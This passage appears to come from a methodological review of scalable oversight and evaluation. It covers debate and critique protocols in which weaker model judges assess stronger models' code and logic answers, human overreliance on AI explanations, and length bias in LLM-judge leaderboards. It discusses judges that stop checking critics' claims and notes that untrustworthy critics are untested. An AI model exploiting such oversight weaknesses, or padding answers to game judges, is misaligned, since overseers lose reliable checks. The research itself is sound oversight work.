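The table gives differences in macro-F1, in hundredths, for five pairings of debaters with a weaker judge. The last column is the share of problems on which the judge gave the same verdict after the full debate as after one critique.

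| Debaters and judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy | One critique minus answer alone | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +17.7 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +14.0 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 | 86.6% |

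Debate helped significantly in the first three pairings but made no significant difference in the other two. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they would probably have missed gains smaller than 3 to 5 points, so they do not claim that the effect in those two pairings was zero.

The gains came mainly from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that gained, wrong acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all solutions when the judge saw a debate instead of a consultancy, and wrong rejections changed by less than 3 points. The proposer's one-sided defence made Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash more likely to accept both right and wrong solutions. When the researchers added it to the bare answer on the logic puzzles, Opus 4.5 wrongly rejected 2.5% of solutions instead of 21.0%, but wrongly accepted 27.7% instead of 16.0%. Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction.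 The critic made these judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

### Leaving out the rebuttals

One critique helped the judge as much as the whole debate. In the pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats 94% to 99% of the time. This is stronger evidence than similar scores, because the judge could score equally in both formats while getting different problems wrong. The later speeches changed one verdict in 120 with Gemini, seven in 119 with Opus, and 36 in 976 with the larger Qwen pairing. Of those 36, 22 went from rejection to acceptance and 14 went the other way. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so the speeches may have had even less effect.

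Similar scores can hide a change in how a judge decides. The rebuttals made the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, more likely to accept solutions. They turned 104 of its rejections into acceptances and only 28 acceptances into rejections. Its error rate hardly moved, because wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of all solutions while wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%.

So the gain came mostly from the critic's independent verdict on the solution and the reasons for it, not from the exchange of rebuttals. That verdict adds information that the answer alone does not contain. The researchers limit this conclusion to judging finished answers, and note that rebuttals might still help when developers train models on debates.

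The ablation removed the proposer's defence together with the critic's later speeches, so it can't show what either does alone. The researchers also didn't test a critic's verdict without its reasons. In the three pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic's verdict. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic misjudged 10.7% of solutions and the judge that read its critique misjudged 11.3%. A version that said only "the critic disagrees" would test how much the reasons matter, and a critique of equal length that only restated the solution would serve as a placebo.

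A developer has reason to use a judge even if it ends up about as accurate as the critic, because the critic is as capable as the model under supervision and may not be trustworthy. The critics in this study had no incentive to mislead, so the study does not show how well the judges would resist a critic that did.

### The control for computation

A debate also uses more computation than a consultancy, which could explain its advantage. Elasky and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test with two independent consultants, each writing and defending its own program. They report that this did not close the gap with debate, with differences of +0.021 (p = 0.24) for the larger Qwen pairing and −0.056 (p = 0.003) for the smaller one.

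According to the appendix, these figures are the score with two consultants minus the score with one, though the main text makes them easy to misread as distances from debate. For the larger pairing, one consultant scored 0.695 and two scored 0.717, about 12 points below the 0.833 for debate on almost the same problems. For the smaller pairing, a second consultant lowered the score, but debate had given no gain there, so there was no gap to close. The control therefore supports the main result only for the larger pairing. It also gave the judge a second program to assess rather than a second opinion on the same program.

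The researchers did not run this control on the logic puzzles, leaving it to future work. Their token counts partly make up for its absence. The table gives the judge's error rate in the three pairings that gained, with the tokens used per task, in thousands, in brackets.

| Debaters | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21.7% (21.1) | 19.5% (38.0) | 11.3% (30.6) | 12.1% (60.3) |
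| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.2% (25.9) | 19.2% (59.1) | 9.2% (43.4) | 8.3% (89.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% (25.1) | 30.3% (89.6) | 20.0% (57.2) | 19.3% (107.9) |

In all three pairings, including the two on logic puzzles, a single critique used fewer tokens than a consultancy and led to an error rate about 8 to 10 points lower. Total computation therefore can't explain the improvement. However, the token counts include what the models wrote while generating and reasoning, so they don't measure how many words the judge had to read.

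### Judges who stop checking

Adding a part can also change how much checking a judge does itself. Claude Opus reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts and marked whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program on an example, or had only repeated what it had read.

| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
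| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

No person checked these ratings, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is much too large to be sampling error. The judges that gained from debate kept checking when a critic appeared, while the other two mostly stopped.

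In one problem with gpt-oss, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. In a problem with the larger Qwen pairing, the critic pointed out that the program allowed totals that no tree could have. The judge devised a new test, traced the program on it and rejected the program, which it had accepted without the critic.

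Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic judges solutions better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions failed in the two pairings that showed no gain, so the results don't show which one matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat the rule as a hypothesis because it comes from only five pairings.

### The same ablation with other instructions

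The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and build their own test. For the larger Qwen pairing, the researchers tried a simpler prompt without these instructions, and also replaced the 35B judge with a 122B model, the same size as the debaters.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
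| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same in every row, so the gain shrank because consultancy improved. With the original prompt, judges sometimes invented bugs in correct programs, and the researchers suspect that the demand for an independent test encouraged this. About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered the consultancy baseline's score, and the researchers use 7.3 points as their estimate for this pairing.

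The simpler prompt lowered the scores of one judge, gpt-oss-20B, by 2 to 7 points in all four formats, partly because the model returned more verdicts that a program couldn't read. The researchers did not repeat the logic puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there might also shrink.

Mistakes in the answer key can also distort an ablation. In earlier work on a different set of programming tasks, debate appeared to make judges accept far more wrong programs, but some of those programs were correct. One task asked for a series of dates including both ends of a range, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test expected nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge accepted them, and the scoring counted this as an error. A review of the 1,140 tasks found at least one flaw in 646 of them.

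### Search results and explanations together

Human studies have added parts in a similar way. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, four groups saw Wikipedia paragraphs, GPT-3.5's explanation, both or neither, in a crossed design. A fifth group saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. Each group had 16 people, and GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong |
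|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Where GPT-3.5 was right, the paragraphs raised accuracy by 18 points on their own but added nothing when shown with the explanation. A test that only removed the paragraphs from the combined format would have made them look useless for these claims. The interaction of −18 points has a rough 95% interval of −31 to −5, so it is probably real, although accuracy may have been close to its ceiling at 87%.

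Where GPT-3.5 was wrong, its explanation lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when shown alone and by 11 when shown with the paragraphs. People read the paragraphs, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim with both and 1.0 with the explanation alone, but wrong verdicts still misled them. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing both rather than the paragraphs alone.

Showing people explanations both for and against the claim greatly reduced overreliance. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where GPT-3.5's single explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. This format changed two things at once by adding a counterargument and removing the single verdict. It is also a weaker form of criticism than one from a critic who may agree, since the prompt demanded an argument for each side even if none existed. In 26.9% of the explanations people gave for their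 judgements, they said that both sides had reached the same answer, which they adopted.

The time people spent judging does not explain these differences well. Across all the groups, the correlation between time and accuracy was 0.099, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Within the groups, it ranged from 0.148 with paragraphs and explanation to −0.539 with the explanation alone. The researchers describe all of these correlations as weak, but −0.539 is not. People who spent longer on the explanation alone tended to do worse, perhaps because they were unsure.

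Lengths were not matched, and the effect of the much longer paragraphs combines their evidence, their length and the reading they demanded.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a full factorial experiment with 308 people, varying whether an AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to three sources. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and saw each combination once.

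| Reply | Accuracy, right answer | Accuracy, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanation made people more likely to adopt the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped with both right and wrong answers, but they helped less with wrong answers when an explanation was also present (6 points instead of 10). These figures suggest that sources alone give the best overall accuracy when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and that sources with an explanation do better above that. Explanations therefore seem to improve overall accuracy when a system is usually right, although people would catch fewer of its mistakes.

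The researchers deliberately made these questions difficult by keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were unusually believable. When answers came with no support, people accepted 78% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones. The break-even point could be quite different with ordinary questions.

The explanation and the sources also had overlapping effects on people's opinions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the justification for a correct answer with neither at 2.58. The explanation alone raised the rating to 5.52, sources alone raised it to 4.45, and both together raised it only to 5.99.

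Three links add few words to a reply but may lead to long web pages. People clicked on at least one link in 26% of the replies that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% for those who clicked and 24.2% for those who didn't. This comparison was not randomised, and people who click may be more careful anyway. An experimenter could test how much of the benefit comes from the pages themselves by giving some people links to irrelevant pages. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, and the researchers warn that bad links might make a reply look more trustworthy without making it easier to check.

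Misplaced trust was also lower when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One said that most South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as 213 million and 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time with these three explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones. But Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so all 155 judgements of self-contradictory explanations came from the same three questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Writing each wrong explanation with and without a contradiction would show whether the contradictions caused the difference.

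Lengths were not matched here either. Deleting the explanation left a single sentence in place of a paragraph of up to about 180 words. No placebo replaced the deleted text, so the effect of the explanation includes the effect of having more text.

### Ten forms of help for human raters

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested ten forms of help that differed in which parts they included. Paid raters judged whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, chosen quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict. Its confidence score was the share of 50 attempts that agreed on the verdict.

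On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or less, the raters were right more often, 71.3% of the time compared with 60.5%. The researchers used the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest, which gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

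Raters who got help did best with the search results and quotations alone, and the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the 89.3% is from an earlier round of ratings. If the fact-checker's share of the work stayed the same, the raters were right about 85% of the time on the 280 sentences. The evidence alone helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. When raters also saw its verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much.

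A second opinion helped the model judges in Elasky and colleagues' study, probably because the critics were better than the judges in the pairings that gained. The verdict probably hurt these raters because the fact-checker was worse than they were on the sentences they had to rate. The search results would be useful to the raters whether the fact-checker was better or worse than they were, since they could weigh the evidence without adopting its conclusion.

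Jain and colleagues built the ten forms by filtering the output of one fact-checker, so the evidence in different forms came from the same searches. But filtering also made the forms differ in length, and the evidence-only form may have gained from being shorter as well as from leaving out the verdict. Testing every combination of the five parts (search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence) would have taken 32 forms, so some interactions between the parts remain unmeasured.

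The ranking also changed as raters gained practice. The evidence stopped helping them, and the forms that revealed the fact-checker's conclusion made them less accurate. An ablation that tested only newcomers would have led to the choice of a display that does not help experienced raters.

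## Adjusting for length after the experiment

Jain and colleagues' ten displays differed in length, and so did the formats in most of the other experiments. An analyst who can't rerun the study may try to remove the effect of length statistically. The best-known methods come from chatbot rankings, where a judge picks the better of two answers. To use them for checkability, the analyst compares formats instead of chatbots and measures whether the judge's verdict was right instead of which answer won.

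### Setting the length difference to zero

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the win rate, the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. Developers could raise it by making their models write more, so the researchers asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

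They first fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. Leaving out the baseline's own terms, which never change, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to instruction *x* is

*P* = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + ψ · γₓ)

Here θ is the tested model's strength, Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of those differences. The last term allows for the difficulty of the instruction, γₓ. The function tanh flattens out, so each extra stretch of text counts for less than the one before. The researchers then set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions:

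length-controlled win rate = 100 · average over *x* of logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ)

Suppose a model is as good as the baseline (θ and ψ are zero) and φ is 0.8. It wins 65% of comparisons if its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and 68% if they are two standard deviations longer. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. These are the results for the baseline model itself, a version of GPT-4 Turbo:

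| Instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give detail | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The correction shrank the gap between concise and detailed answers from 41 points to 10. It also moved some models a long way in the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places.

After the correction for length, the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also tend to favour long answers, so the closer agreement suggests that the model judge favoured length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the corrected score is unaffected by length.

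The method assumes that only the difficulty of the instruction can make answers both short and bad. The researchers showed how badly this assumption can fail by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A regression without safeguards attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small unless the data strongly support a large value lowered the prediction to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

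### Style terms in public rankings

Length-controlled win rates soon became a standard figure in papers on training methods, such as *RainbowPO* (2024). Public rankings based on people's votes adopted the same idea. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that works out each chatbot's strength from which ones beat which. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, added terms for length and for three kinds of formatting:

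| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Voters seemed to like lists, but the coefficient for lists fell by 72% when length was added to the model. The coefficient for length fell by only 7% when formatting was added. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore overlapped with that of length. This would happen if voters liked the extra material in answers with lists, or if lists were merely common in answers to questions that need long answers.

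With all four terms included, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality, since writing out the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomised trials to address this.

Later rankings have added more terms. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the Chatbot Arena method to control for how positive an answer sounds, and gave the same warning about unobserved confounders. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still corrects by regression. A May 2026 entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two new terms for votes collected in a new way. One corrects for voters' preference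 for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when its developer also made the model used earlier in the conversation.

Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length. If a site places answers at random, a better answer is no more likely to appear on the left, so the correction can't remove a real difference in quality. Better answers may well be longer, though, so correcting for length could remove part of that difference.

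### When length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that model judges favour long answers mainly because those answers contain more information. They split an answer's quality into desirability (whether it is correct, consistent, inoffensive and so on) and "information mass", the amount of information it contains, which they estimate with a statistical measure called entropy.

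When the researchers pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times in a row, length tripled and information mass stayed the same, but the win rate fell below that of the originals. This agrees with a test by Zheng and colleagues, in which GPT-4 usually did not favor answers padded with repeated lists. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to the originals. But information mass and the win rate both rose when the researchers asked for comprehensive answers and fell when they asked for brief ones.

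The experiment does not fully separate information from length, since asking for a comprehensive answer changes both. Pasting an answer three times is also an odd way to add length, and judges may have penalized the repetition. Still, the results are consistent with this judge rewarding the information in the extra words. If so, setting the length term to zero removes some credit for useful information along with the bias. In the contract example, the numbered list is 140 words longer than the prose partly because it has three more reasons and three quotations. A regression on word count would attribute the value of those additions to length.

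Hu and colleagues instead proposed comparing answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each tested answer with the reference in its band. They also asked people to judge. The table shows how often each of three kinds of GPT-4 answer won.

| Kind of answer | People, ordinary reference | People, reference of similar length | Length-controlled win rate |
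|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

They compare the last column with the first, find gaps of 7 to 24 points, and conclude that the regression is unreliable. That comparison is unfair because the length-controlled figure predicts preferences at equal length, while the first column records preferences at unequal length. The middle column is a better comparison, and it reduces the gaps to between 2 and 10 points. The largest gap is for the answers meant to be relevant and logical as well as detailed. People preferred them to references of similar length, but the regression rated them equal to the baseline. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the correction removed credit for quality.

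Their alternative assumes that GPT-4 writes equally good references at every length, which they acknowledge may not be true. If its 150-word references are worse than its longer ones, concise answers will score too high against them. They also used the same model to write the references and to judge the answers.

Preference training, which tends to make answers longer, raised the win rates of a family of open models by less when the models were retested against references of similar length. Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained, depending on the model's size. For the largest model, the gain was 7.0 points instead of 8.3.

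### A false gain from comparing at equal length

Hu and colleagues generated new references for each length band, which is less risky than selecting answers of equal length from existing data. In an invented example, judges are right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, regardless of format.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 100 words, 90% | 250 words, 60% |
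| Structured | 250 words, 90% | 400 words, 60% |

The format makes no difference here, but an analyst who tries to control for length by keeping only the 250-word answers will compare prose on hard questions with structured answers on easy ones. As a result, structure will seem to add 30 points.

A regression makes the same mistake. The formula

accuracy = 110 + 30 · structured − 0.2 · words

where "structured" is 1 for structured answers and 0 for prose, fits all four cells exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no protection. The trouble is that format and difficulty both affect length. Among answers of one length, the prose ones must be there because the question was hard, and the structured ones because the format is wordy. Statisticians call such a common effect a collider. Holding it fixed creates a link between its causes that did not exist before.

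The raw comparison gives the right answer here, because both formats cover the same questions. Adding difficulty to the regression should also help, if the analyst can measure it. Dubois and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard. With the four cells above, though, even a perfect measure of difficulty could not separate format from length, because each structured answer is exactly 150 words longer than the prose answer to the same question. To separate them, answers to questions of the same difficulty need to vary in length within each format.

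Regression might also mislead in the other direction. If a model writes less when it has no idea how to answer, its short answers will be its worst, and the analyst will conclude that brevity makes answers harder to judge.

### Longer answers from stronger models

A benchmark of Colombian law has a similar problem, but with model strength instead of question difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 737 legal questions in writing. Two models, one of them among the 15, scored each answer, mostly on how well its facts agreed with an expert's reference answer. Average answer length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5.

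Models that wrote longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the 15 models, but the correlation was only 0.21 across all 11,055 individual answers. Manrique and colleagues offer two reasons for the link: stronger models write more, and the scoring gives credit for the additional correct content.

The models also answered 305 multiple-choice questions, where the score depends only on the option chosen. They ranked almost the same on these questions as on the written answers (a correlation of 0.94). Model strength alone could therefore explain most of the ranking on written answers. Adjusting the written scores for length would penalize the strongest models, because stronger models also tend to write longer answers.

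The researchers adjusted for length when they looked at style. Dense prose had seemed to go with correct answers, but after they controlled for length, the correlation was −0.31 and not significant (p = 0.27). They conclude that length explained the apparent link. With 15 models, however, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so there might be no link or a fairly strong one. They are right that density alone is poor evidence of quality, but their result doesn't show that the link disappears after adjustment.

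Their study also includes a comparison that adjusting for length could not settle. All 15 models scored higher on open-ended questions (0.475 on average) than on questions that called for one specific point (0.364). The researchers suggest that this is partly because a long answer gives the scorer more correct content to credit. That is plausible, but there were probably few answers of the same length to compare, since open-ended answers averaged 308 words and the others averaged 91, with instructions that limited them to 150.

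### When lengths do not overlap

If one format is always longer than another, a regression still produces an estimate at equal length, but it has to guess what would happen at lengths that never occurred. Suppose prose answers run from 80 to 160 words and average 120, with judges right 65% of the time. Numbered lists run from 200 to 320 words and average 260, with judges right 75% of the time. Within the prose answers, each additional 20 words goes with 1 more point of accuracy. The effect credited to structure depends on what the analyst assumes about prose beyond 160 words:

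| Assumption about longer prose | Predicted accuracy at 260 words | Gain credited to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy keeps rising at the same rate | 72% | 3 points |
| Accuracy levels off at 160 words | 67% | 8 points |
| Accuracy falls at the same rate after 160 words | 62% | 13 points |

All three curves fit the prose answers equally well, so the analyst's choice of curve determines whether length explains most of the 10-point raw gain or none of it. The flattening curve that Dubois and colleagues use is a sensible guess about preferences, but nobody has shown that judge accuracy follows it. Only judges' verdicts on prose answers of 200 to 320 words could settle the question, and someone would have to write those answers first.

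Sorting answers into groups by length doesn't avoid the problem. Dubois and colleagues tested a "length-balanced" win rate, the average of the win rates on answers longer than the baseline's and on answers shorter than it. It agreed slightly less well with Chatbot Arena than the regression (0.95 against 0.98). It was much easier to cheat, since the truncation trick raised it by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression.

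The average is also unstable when one group is small. If a model's answers are longer than the baseline's on 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 count for half of the final score. At a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, compared with about 3.5 for the ordinary win rate.

### Cutting the longer text to fit

Some researchers create the missing overlap by truncating the longer text. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) did this in *CAVEWOMAN*, a study of compressed answers. They told eight models to answer without articles, prepositions or other small words, and compared these answers with the same models' ordinary ones. A separate model checked whether each compressed answer and its ordinary counterpart implied each other.

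For the six models that normally write long answers, 51.9% of the compressed answers were correct but failed this check. Length alone could produce many such failures, because a short answer can't imply every step of a long one. Adeyemi and colleagues name length and style as a confound, so they cut each ordinary answer to the length of its compressed version and ran the check again. The share of answers that were correct but failed rose to 80.4%, and they concluded that length does not explain the differences in wording.

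The second check doesn't justify that conclusion. Truncating a worked solution keeps its opening but removes its result, so the truncated text can't imply the result, which the compressed version usually includes. The largest increase in the share, from 18.3% to 92.0% for GPT-4o on grade-school maths, fits this explanation. Truncation made the two texts equally long but also made their content less alike, so the 80.4% is very little evidence of the size of the original confound.

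A better control would be to ask each model for a short answer in full sentences and compare it with the telegraphic version. Both would be complete and would differ mainly in style. The researchers acknowledge that they also didn't measure how much the wording would have changed simply because the compressed answers came from different instructions.

### What to report

A study that compares formats of different lengths needs to give the raw difference first, because that figure needs the fewest assumptions. Adjusted figures belong next to it, each with the assumption behind it:

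| Figure | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference on the same questions | The total effect of switching format | Judges are similar in each format, preferably through random assignment |
| Difference among answers of similar length | The structure effect at that length, if content also matches | Questions in each length band are equally hard in both formats |
| Regression with length held equal | The predicted difference at one chosen length | The curve is right, and no omitted factor affects both length and accuracy |

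Readers can't assess the second and third figures without the distribution of lengths in each format, because two formats that average 120 and 260 words might overlap a lot or not at all. The median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of answers in the range both formats cover would be enough. Giving lengths separately for easy and hard questions would reveal the false gain in the invented example, where the 250-word answers came from hard questions in one format and easy ones in the other.

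An honest summary of the overlap example would report that lists raised accuracy by 10 points, that the lists and prose did not overlap in length, and that the estimated gain at equal length ranges from 3 to 13 points across three plausible curves. Publishing only the middle estimate of 8 would hide how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

The adjustment should also be separate for right and wrong answers. If length only makes judges more trusting, they will accept more of both. The effects on accuracy can then cancel, in which case a regression on all the verdicts together will show no length effect to remove.
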